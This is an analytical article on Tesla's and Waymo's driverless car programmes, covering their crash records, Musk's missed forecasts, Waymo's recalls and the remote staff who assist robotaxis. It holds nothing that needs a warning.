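Tesla also doesn't use detailed street maps like Waymo's. Its software uses a much simpler map for navigation and works out the lanes, signs and kerbs from the camera images as it drives. This lets FSD work in a town no Tesla engineer has visited, and Tesla has no detailed map to keep up to date. But the car has to recognise everything afresh each time. In August 2026 a Tesla robotaxi turned right at a large junction in Austin, drove into a corner closed off by bollards, stopped for several seconds,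 then hit two of them while trying to squeeze out. The bollards had been there since at least February 2024, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*, so a detailed map would probably have included them.

Tesla's greatest advantage is how much its customers drive. By October 2016 they had driven 222 million miles on Autopilot, while Google's test cars had driven 1.5 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla vehicles are getting smarter*. By spring 2026 they were adding about 29 million FSD miles a day. If a strange situation occurred once every 10 million miles, Tesla's customers would encounter it about three times a day, while Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 20 times in their 200 million autonomous miles. The cars can't upload everything they record, so Tesla collects short clips of moments that look useful, such as when a driver suddenly takes over.

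In early 2024 Tesla changed how the software uses this data. Previously, neural networks interpreted the camera images, and more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, by Musk's count, determined what the car should do. Version 12 of FSD replaced most of that code with one end-to-end network trained on clips of people driving. Such a network can learn behavior that is hard to write as rules, such as how far to edge forward at a blind junction. It can also learn bad habits, such as not stopping completely at stop signs, which most people don't do, and engineers can't correct a mistake by changing one line of code.

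Copying human drivers also gives the network few examples of rare emergencies. Tesla has therefore added reinforcement learning, which trains the software by rewarding good results, and says in its 2026 update that it improved this training to handle rare, "long-tail" cases better. The robotaxis and customers' cars run software with largely the same architecture, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, so progress on one should help the other.

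### Musk's forecasts

Musk has repeatedly given dates for the last step.

| Date of forecast | What Musk predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis until June 2025, when it started with about a dozen |
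| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car |
| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas, and no safety drivers in large parts of Austin, by the end of 2025 | Tesla still had two areas, and gave its first rides without an employee in January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data | Customers passed 10 billion in spring 2026, but still had to supervise |

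techyes, a site that copies news articles, has the July 2025 forecast, and VectorShift, in a machine-written summary of the earnings call, has the October one.

The 2019 forecast was wrong about the software. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so it had roughly the number of vehicles Musk had forecast, though not all of them had the right computer. He assumed that within about a year the software would be good enough to drive without anyone watching it. Tesla took more than six years to reach that point, and then only with a few cars in parts of one city.

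Musk's recent predictions have missed by less. The first Austin rides without an employee in the car came three weeks after his deadline, although with only "a few" cars, far fewer than he had promised. Tesla also reached the 10-billion-mile threshold, but mileage doesn't measure how many nines of reliability have been added. Particle News reports that, after reaching it, Tesla expected to release unsupervised driving to customers no earlier than the last quarter of 2026.

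### From monitors to empty cars

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys. An employee called a safety monitor sat in each one, usually in the front passenger seat, and could stop the car. In October, Tesla reported that the Austin fleet had driven 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat. At that time, a safety monitor still rode in the front passenger seat.

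Tesla began removing safety monitors from its Austin robotaxis on 22 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, saying that "a few" cars would run without them. Tesla extended the driverless service to Dallas and Houston in April, but growth was slow at first. That spring it had 33 driverless cars in the three cities, according to Particle News. In July it added Miami, Orlando and Tampa, EVwire reports. In the Bay Area it still used a safety driver.

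The mileage then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| 22 January | First rides |
| 22 July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million |
| 2 December | 10 million, possibly including supervised miles |

Electrek points out that the 620,000 miles between the July and September announcements took only six weeks. If all the miles in the last row are driverless, Tesla drove about 8 million in nine weeks, or roughly 100 miles a day for each of 1,300 cars. A busy taxi can drive that far, but the fleet was smaller for much of the period, so each car would have had to average more. The total may therefore include some supervised driving.

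The fleet is also hard to count. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reports that on 17 November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, but warns that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. On 2 December Robotaxi Tracker, which relies partly on public sightings, listed just over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in all cities, according to Kothari. The gap between registered and active cars was much wider in September. Early that month Tesla had 420 driverless cars registered in Texas, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Later that month, Lambert's *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (2026) reported that only eight had been active in Austin over the previous week.

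More than half of the driverless cars Tesla has registered in Texas are now Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began service with them in Austin on 3 September, and by early December they were also operating in Dallas, with Miami due on 10 December. NHTSA opened an audit on the day of the launch (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some safety standards don't apply to a car without manual controls.

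The Cybercab had eight reported crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless taxi service, at about five miles an hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that injured people happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard, so they matter for judging Tesla's testing but shouldn't be included in a crash rate for the taxi service.

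### The robotaxi crash filings

On the July earnings call, Elluswamy said there had been "zero notable incidents" with the driverless fleet, and that any reports were of other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis, according to Smart Cities Dive. Tesla's filings with NHTSA give a fuller count. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), published in his newsletter Motorhead, the Tesla critic Brad Munchen found 43 robotaxi crashes in the filings from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor in the car and 24 without. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43.

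Tesla's robotaxis had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about one every 80,000 miles. The average American vehicle is in a crash of some kind every 141,000 miles, if the National Safety Council's estimate of unreported crashes is right. Tesla's crash rate is higher, but its robotaxis drive mostly in cities, where crashes are more common, and its filings may include bumps that a human driver would forget.

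Tesla's driverless cars crashed less often per mile in September than they had before, although the numbers are small. Munchen stresses that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving much more. September accounted for about half of all driverless miles up to the end of that month and only a quarter of the crashes.

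In October Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report. It covers 3.1 million miles without an injury or an airbag deployment, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written brief. One of the seven cities is in California, where Tesla uses safety drivers, so some of those miles may not be driverless. The claim of no injuries also conflicts with Munchen's count, which includes a driverless crash in August or September that put somebody in hospital. Tesla may have left out some injuries that are in the filings, or the brief may have dropped a qualification.

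In the same report, Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance, or one every 345,000 miles. At the national average of one per 1.07 million miles for each vehicle, they would have had about three. Tesla's higher estimate makes its cars look safer by comparison, though city streets are more dangerous than the average road, which may justify some of the difference.

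### What the supervised record measures

Tesla reports that customers' cars have one major crash every 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one every 660,000 miles for typical American driving, which makes FSD look eight times safer. Tesla counts a crash as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, and attributes the crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

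NHTSA uses a different rule for driver assistance. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that carmakers must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact and somebody was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Lambert accepts that this may simply reflect how many miles its customers drive. But Tesla blacks out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none, so outsiders can't check what Tesla's software did.

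The mix of roads also makes Tesla's system look safer than it is. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and 58% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were on highways. If human drivers had one crash per million miles on highways and three in cities, and did a third of their driving on highways, they would average 2.3 crashes per million miles. A system that was just as safe on each kind of road, but drove 58% of its miles on highways, would average 1.8 and look about a fifth safer.

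That is far less than a factor of eight, so the mix explains only part of Tesla's advantage. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and owners choose when to switch FSD on.

The city share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, and Munchen attributes the growing number of serious crashes to harder city driving. That can't be the whole reason, because highway crashes in which airbags deployed in Teslas on driver assistance rose 160% in the first nine months of 2026, even though the highway share of miles fell.

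The largest problem with the supervised figure is that it measures the car and the owner together. A dangerous mistake by the software leads to a crash only if the owner also fails to correct it. If we ignore crashes that neither could have prevented, the distance the software would go between crashes on its own is

5.3 million × (1 − share of crashes the owner prevents)

| Share of software crashes the owner prevents | Miles between major crashes without the owner |
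|---|---|
| 50% | 2.65 million |
| 90% | 530,000 |
| 99% | 53,000 |
| 99.9% | 5,300 |

All four rows fit Tesla's published record. In the first, the software alone is much safer than the typical driver. In the last, a car driving 10,000 miles a year would have about two major crashes a year. We can't choose between the rows without knowing how often owners prevent a crash, and we can't work that out from Tesla's crash figures.

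### Why people stop watching

Owners probably prevent a smaller share of crashes as the software improves, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. If FSD made a dangerous mistake every ten miles, owners would keep their eyes on the road. If it made one every 10,000 miles, the average owner would have to watch for most of a year to catch a single mistake.

Owners who relax as the software improves can cancel out the gain in safety. Suppose the software makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes, but owners catch 90% of them instead of 99%. They miss ten times as large a share, so the car crashes as often as before, and the supervised record doesn't show that the software has gained a nine.

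Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and colleagues measured this loss of attention in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). They lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month and filmed them driving. Half had a Volvo that could control its speed and keep to the centre of its lane. By the end of the month, drivers using that system were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or do something else, such as use a phone. They were also 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving without it. Ten drivers is a small sample, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. But the change over the month suggests that drivers paid less attention because they had grown used to the system.

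NHTSA found similar behaviour in Autopilot crashes. When it closed an investigation in April 2024, it reported 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, which would usually have given an attentive driver time to brake. In 19 of these, the hazard had been visible for at least ten seconds.

Tesla monitors drivers through a cabin camera and warns them when they look away. In December 2023 it recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. Tesla also encourages drivers to use FSD more. According to its 2026 update, its insurance business gives every mile driven with FSD a perfect safety score, which lowers the owner's premium.

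Google's team had encountered driver inattention a decade earlier, when it let employees try its freeway driver assistance. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that videos had shown the employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. This was a major reason the team dropped the product.

### Which method scales better

Karpathy believes Tesla will win in the long run. He told Patel that Waymo got an early start because it could pack so many sensors into a car, but that Tesla took "a much more scalable approach" and the industry will end up looking more like Tesla. The argument is mostly about cost. Tesla builds well over a million cars a year that already carry the cameras and computer, and it doesn't need to map a city in detail before driving there. Its customers also pay for the testing. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions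 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

In a 2021 interview with the German *Manager Magazin*, Krafcik called it a misconception that a company can keep improving driver assistance until one day it leaps to full autonomy. If Dolgov is right that the last fraction of a per cent is the hard part, a product that works everywhere with supervision may be no closer to driving unsupervised in even one place.

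Tesla's progress in 2026 is a partial answer to Krafcik, since a system that began as driver assistance now carries passengers without a driver. But Tesla had to use some of Waymo's methods. It opened one city at a time, put employees in the first cars and limited the service to set areas. It has stayed mainly in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than most states. Tesla reached six metropolitan areas within six months of its first driverless rides, much faster than Waymo's early expansion, although the first fleets were tiny.

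Waymo is still well ahead of Tesla in miles driven. Musk declared victory after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in October. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationwide. If Tesla's 10 million miles are nearly all driverless, the gap has probably narrowed since.

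Karpathy's case depends most on the cars Tesla has already sold, and none of their owners can yet stop watching the road. Many of those cars will need new computers. Musk admitted in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace them in older cars whose owners had bought FSD. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that on the October 2026 call, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027 but skipped a popular shareholder question about the replacements. Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reports that Tesla also hopes to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so its buyers will not be able to take over if it makes a mistake.

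## How rare failures are found and fixed

A company that runs driverless cars has to find and repair the software's mistakes itself. Its engineers repeatedly pick out an odd event, work out its cause, change the software and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and its recall filings show how engineers used this process to handle each problem.

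### The repair loop

The search for rare failures begins with a robotaxi's log, which records what its sensors detect and what its software does. The company flags moments that look odd, such as a collision, hard braking, a long stop, a request for remote assistance or a rider's complaint. This method works badly when the software makes a mistake without any sign of trouble. In April 2026 some of Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp because the software didn't recognise them. Missing a closure sign doesn't trigger braking or a request for help, so the log can look like that of an ordinary drive. The company may learn of the mistake only from a road crew, the police or a frightened passenger.

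Next, engineers sort the events by cause and decide which matter most. A fleet of thousands of cars produces too many events for people to study each one closely, and the first sign of a serious fault can look like an isolated event. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to five miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm, the sign that swings out to hold traffic while children cross. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event, but its engineers didn't find the fault until October, when they were looking into a rise in such cases. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

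Engineers then rebuild the event in simulation and vary it. If a car has misread a lane closure, they can run thousands of versions with different cone spacing, lighting and speeds for the truck ahead. Waymo made varied synthetic scenarios of this kind before it opened its freeway service, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, a DeepLearning.AI article. But engineers may vary the wrong things. If the car failed because the cones were on a bend, it may pass every test on a straight road and still have the fault.

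Engineers can repair the fault by retraining a neural network on new examples, writing a specific rule, or restricting where and when the cars drive. Retraining can fix many related situations at once, but it can also change other behavior unintentionally. A rule is more predictable, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. A restriction takes effect immediately but leaves the fault in the software.

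Before releasing a change, engineers rerun old cases to make sure the car still handles them. This is regression testing, and the school-bus fault shows why it is needed. Waymo's software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses, and it caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the old feature then drove the car on to clear the way. A test that ended when the car stopped for the bus would have missed the fault, because the mistake came when the car started again.

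Finally, the company approves the release, sends it out in stages and watches the results. Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the school-bus repair on 30 October, outside the normal release schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. On 2 December the company's Safety Board decided on a recall, which is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect. The recall required no further work on the cars, because Waymo owns them and had already updated their software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault.

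It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the known violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). But the two periods are hard to compare, because Waymo's cars drove for about two months with the original fault and for a year after the repair, when the fleet was growing. If the update had cut violations from six a month to one and a half, ten months of school would still have produced 15, more than the 12 in the two months before. The update may have helped a lot, but it clearly didn't stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

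### Why the long tail slows repairs

A simple example shows why repairs bring large gains at first and small ones later. Suppose a car fails once every 10,000 miles, or 1,000 times in 10 million miles. Ten common situations cause 50 failures each, half the total. The other half come from 5,000 rare situations, each of which causes one failure every 100 million miles. Engineers fix one situation at a time, starting with the most common.

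| Situations fixed | Failures per 10 million miles | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 499 | 20,040 |
| 1,010 | 400 | 25,000 |
| 4,010 | 100 | 100,000 |

The first ten repairs double the distance between failures, but the next ten increase it by only 0.2%, although each may take just as much work. The team needs 4,010 repairs to gain one nine.

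In practice, one repair often covers many situations, because a network retrained on a few strange work zones will probably handle others better too. If each repair fixed only one situation, nobody would have a driverless taxi service. If each repair in the tail fixed 100 situations, the team would need 50 repairs for its nine instead of 4,010. The speed of the march of nines therefore depends heavily on how widely each repair applies. Waymo's faster recent launches suggest that many of its repairs apply widely.

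The team also has to find a rare situation before fixing it. With 500 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, it would wait 2,000 days on average to meet any particular one of the 5,000 situations. With 5,000 cars, it would wait 200 days. This is a strong reason to expand the fleet before the software is perfect.

But the larger fleet also fails ten times as often at the same level of reliability. In the model, 500 cars start with five failures a day and 5,000 cars with 50. A company's software can improve while the public hears about more failures, and this may be part of what happened to Waymo in 2026. As Waymo expanded, its cars kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

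Repairs can also add failures. In the model, fixing one rare situation removes 0.1 failures per 10 million miles, while a change that creates a common problem adds 50. If one repair in 500 did this, it would cancel the benefit of the other 499 until engineers found the problem. So the rarer the failures a team is fixing, the more its progress depends on regression testing.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car instead of stopping it.

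The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where floods were likely. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall on 6 May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

A restriction like this only helps if the company predicts where the water will be. Later in May a Waymo car stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused service there, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). By mid-November it had also paused service in San Francisco after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to an Engadget headline linked in Binkowski's *Waymo Doesn’t Do Freeways, Can’t Drive In The Rain* (2026). The April restriction targeted faster roads, so it may not have covered the streets in either city.

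### Freeway construction zones

Driver assistance for freeways is fairly easy to build, but removing the driver there is very difficult, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The journalist Andrew Hawkins, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), writes that many people in the industry assumed freeways would be the easy part.

Waymo carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year before it opened freeway service to riders in November 2025. It had also tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. About five months after the service opened, its cars began driving into construction zones.

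| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Suspended freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software again on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Suspended freeway rides nationwide after California's order and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

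In Phoenix, the cars missed signs that closed the ramps. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off the next lane. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A closed lane often has a clear stretch of road in it, so software that is avoiding a slow truck may treat that lane as the safest place to go. One passenger, quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), wrote that his car went through cones, swerved round trucks and sped away from the police, and that he "felt utterly helpless".

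Waymo filed the recall on 17 June, and by 29 June it had updated every car capable of driverless operation. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. But public riders in the Bay Area were still waiting for freeway trips at the end of July, so the first weeks probably involved tests or employee rides.

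The cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released an update intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 9 November three cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones. These seem to be the three cars that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, which would put it before the update. The filing's later date is more likely, because KQED reported on 17 November that the incident happened the previous week (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

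A day after the three cars entered the closure, another Waymo met police holding traffic back with a rolling roadblock. It tried to overtake them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order will stay in force until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

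Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering the same 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. This second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already finished the repair for hand signals on 6 November. It has no permanent repair for closed lanes, and its freeway service had not resumed by 30 November.

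After the June recall, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving car safety, had argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company should have investigated urgently after the first incident on 11 April instead of waiting for five more a week later. He counted freeway construction as the third problem, after floods and school buses, that had recurred after Waymo tried a quick fix. The autumn failures strengthen his case. A quick restriction is a sensible way to protect people while engineers look for the cause, but Waymo twice put cars back on freeways before it had a repair that worked.

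None of the incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, which is reassuring about the cars' ability to avoid people and objects. But a construction crew needs traffic to stay out of the closed lane altogether, and a company that counted only crashes would have recorded no failures in those weeks.

The incidents came in clusters, which makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Of the 24 in the table, 15 happened on three days. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive may well do the same. Several weeks without an incident after an update may mean that the repair works, or only that no crew has set out cones in the arrangement that causes the error.

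### Reliability in a new operating domain

By May 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 170 million autonomous miles, according to the Miami Herald, most of them on surface streets. Much of what engineers fixed there also helps on freeways, such as recognising other vehicles and predicting when they will change lanes. But cars rarely encounter closed ramps or rolling roadblocks in city driving, and some manoeuvres that are safe on a side street, such as stopping to ask for help, are dangerous on a freeway.

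Even a small amount of driving in a new domain can undo a lot of progress. Suppose a company's cars fail 20 times as often per mile on freeways as on surface streets, and the company moves a tenth of their miles from surface streets to freeways. Their overall failure rate will be 0.9 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 times what it was, which is a loss of almost half a nine even though the software is no worse.

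Moving to a new city is usually a smaller change than moving to freeways. Freeways have their own common and rare failures, so engineers have to start near the top of the repair table again. Sataua reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways, but with specialists behind the wheel again.

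## The people who help driverless cars from a distance

Engineers can't fix every rare failure before a car encounters it, so robotaxi companies employ people who help from a distance when the software is unsure. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, how this remote help works. Their replies, including Aurora (2026), are the most detailed public account so far.

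### How a car gets an answer

Suppose a van blocks a narrow street and the software can't determine whether it is about to leave. The car slows down or stops, and the software sends a request for help with images from the car's cameras. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, the request includes the car's proposed plan. An agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the van. The software follows the suggestion only if the car's sensors show that the way is clear at that moment.

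At Waymo, each request goes to an available agent with the right training, and nobody watches a particular car. The software often sends a request before it has determined that it needs help, then keeps working on the problem. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. When an agent answers, the exchange usually takes seconds. Some requests, such as a check that the cabin is clean, have little to do with driving.

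The software can also reject an agent's guidance or delay following it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow an agent's path because a cyclist was about to ride into it, then rejoined traffic once the road was clear.

This safeguard is weaker when the software needs help interpreting a scene. A Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an agent gave the car wrong information, according to federal investigators cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when it requests help because it can't interpret a bus's signals, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

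### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes over a mobile network. Delay makes this dangerous. Signals take about a quarter of a second to travel between a Waymo car and the company's staff in the Philippines, so sending a picture and getting a reply takes about half a second. A car at 25 miles an hour travels 18 feet in that time. A stopped car that needs advice about a blocked lane can wait that long.

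The table shows what the companies told Markey and his staff, with delays in thousandths of a second (ms).

| Company | Where the staff work | Can they drive the car? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for clearing a fast lane | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
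| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has found the delay at which remote advice becomes dangerous. It also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half the total, need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve, and that only its American staff handle collisions and other emergencies.

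Waymo said in February that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla calls remote driving a last resort, but its operators have crashed five times while doing it, according to Lambert's (2026) count of Tesla's filings with NHTSA in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes the filings on three of the crashes. In July 2025 an operator took over a car that wouldn't move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May an operator trying to free a car from a dead-end road in Houston drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The cars in the first two crashes had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights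 the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. Companies file these reports only after a crash, so the data excludes any takeover that went well, and Tesla doesn't disclose how many did. Munchen's newsletter Motorhead adds that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving at the time. These reports confirm the difference in method, but they can't show how well Tesla's operators drive. In four of Tesla's five cases, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue, so the crashes also show situations its software couldn't handle alone.

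Tesla argues that remote driving lets an operator move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a field crew or the police. Waymo's method has a weakness here. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### How much help the cars need

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Many of those cars are parked or charging at any given moment, so Waymo's mileage gives a better estimate of how many cars each agent covers. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were driving at once, or 23 for each agent. A post shared by the website Human Progress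 presents the higher figure, 43 cars per agent, as hard evidence that the cars handle nearly everything alone.

The same figures imply that the average ride received less than two minutes of help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which comes to about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 rides, even if the agents were never idle.

In November 2023, Cruise said that its cars requested help every four to five miles and were being helped 2 to 4% of the time, and that it had one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

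None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, but argues that publishing the number would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also withheld any records of crashes or near misses that an agent's advice had contributed to. Tesla did not say how many operators it has. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these are shares, and the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

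Waymo also argues that a raw count of requests means little, since its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection, but Markey also asked how often a person's input changed what the car did, and Waymo withheld that number too. It would be a good measure of how often the software needs human help, including the many times when nothing goes wrong.

### Whether the person is still there

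Karpathy's remark that the person has only moved out of sight is partly true, because Waymo relies on its agents to keep the service running. But they do far less work than drivers would. Waymo's cars cover about ten miles for each ride, including the empty miles between passengers, which takes 40 minutes at 15 miles an hour. Waymo's agents work for less than two of the 40 minutes that a taxi driver would, so about 95% of the driving labour has gone.

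Remote agents also have a different job from safety drivers, who watch for mistakes that the software hasn't noticed. A remote agent usually becomes involved only after the software has detected a problem, and an answer that takes seconds comes too late to prevent most collisions. So Waymo's agents can't be secretly doing the work of safety drivers.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, is less willing to accept Waymo's definition of the role. He thinks a case could be made that a Waymo car drops to level 2 for some tens of seconds while it asks for help, then returns to level 4. Waymo points to a 2025 outside audit, which found that its agents' work met the industry's definition of assistance. The dispute matters for deciding who is responsible when an agent's advice leads to a crash, but it barely changes how much human work the cars need.

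The larger omission from the 95% figure is the other staff who support the fleet. Waymo says that remote agents are a small part of its support staff. Others clean and charge the cars, talk to riders and collect cars that can't move. A taxi driver does much of this work too, so the labour saved on the whole service is well below 95%.

### How many cars one person can help

If one helper replaces the drivers of 20 cars, the company saves 95% of the driving labour. One helper can cover that many cars only if they seldom need help. The table below is based on the assumptions that each request takes 30 seconds of a helper's time, that cars average 15 miles an hour, and that helpers are busy half the time, so that somebody is usually free.

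| Cars per helper | Driving labour saved | Help each car can use per hour | Miles between requests | Longest wait if every car asks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 1.25 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 95% | 1.5 minutes | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 50 | 98% | 36 seconds | 12.5 | 25 minutes |

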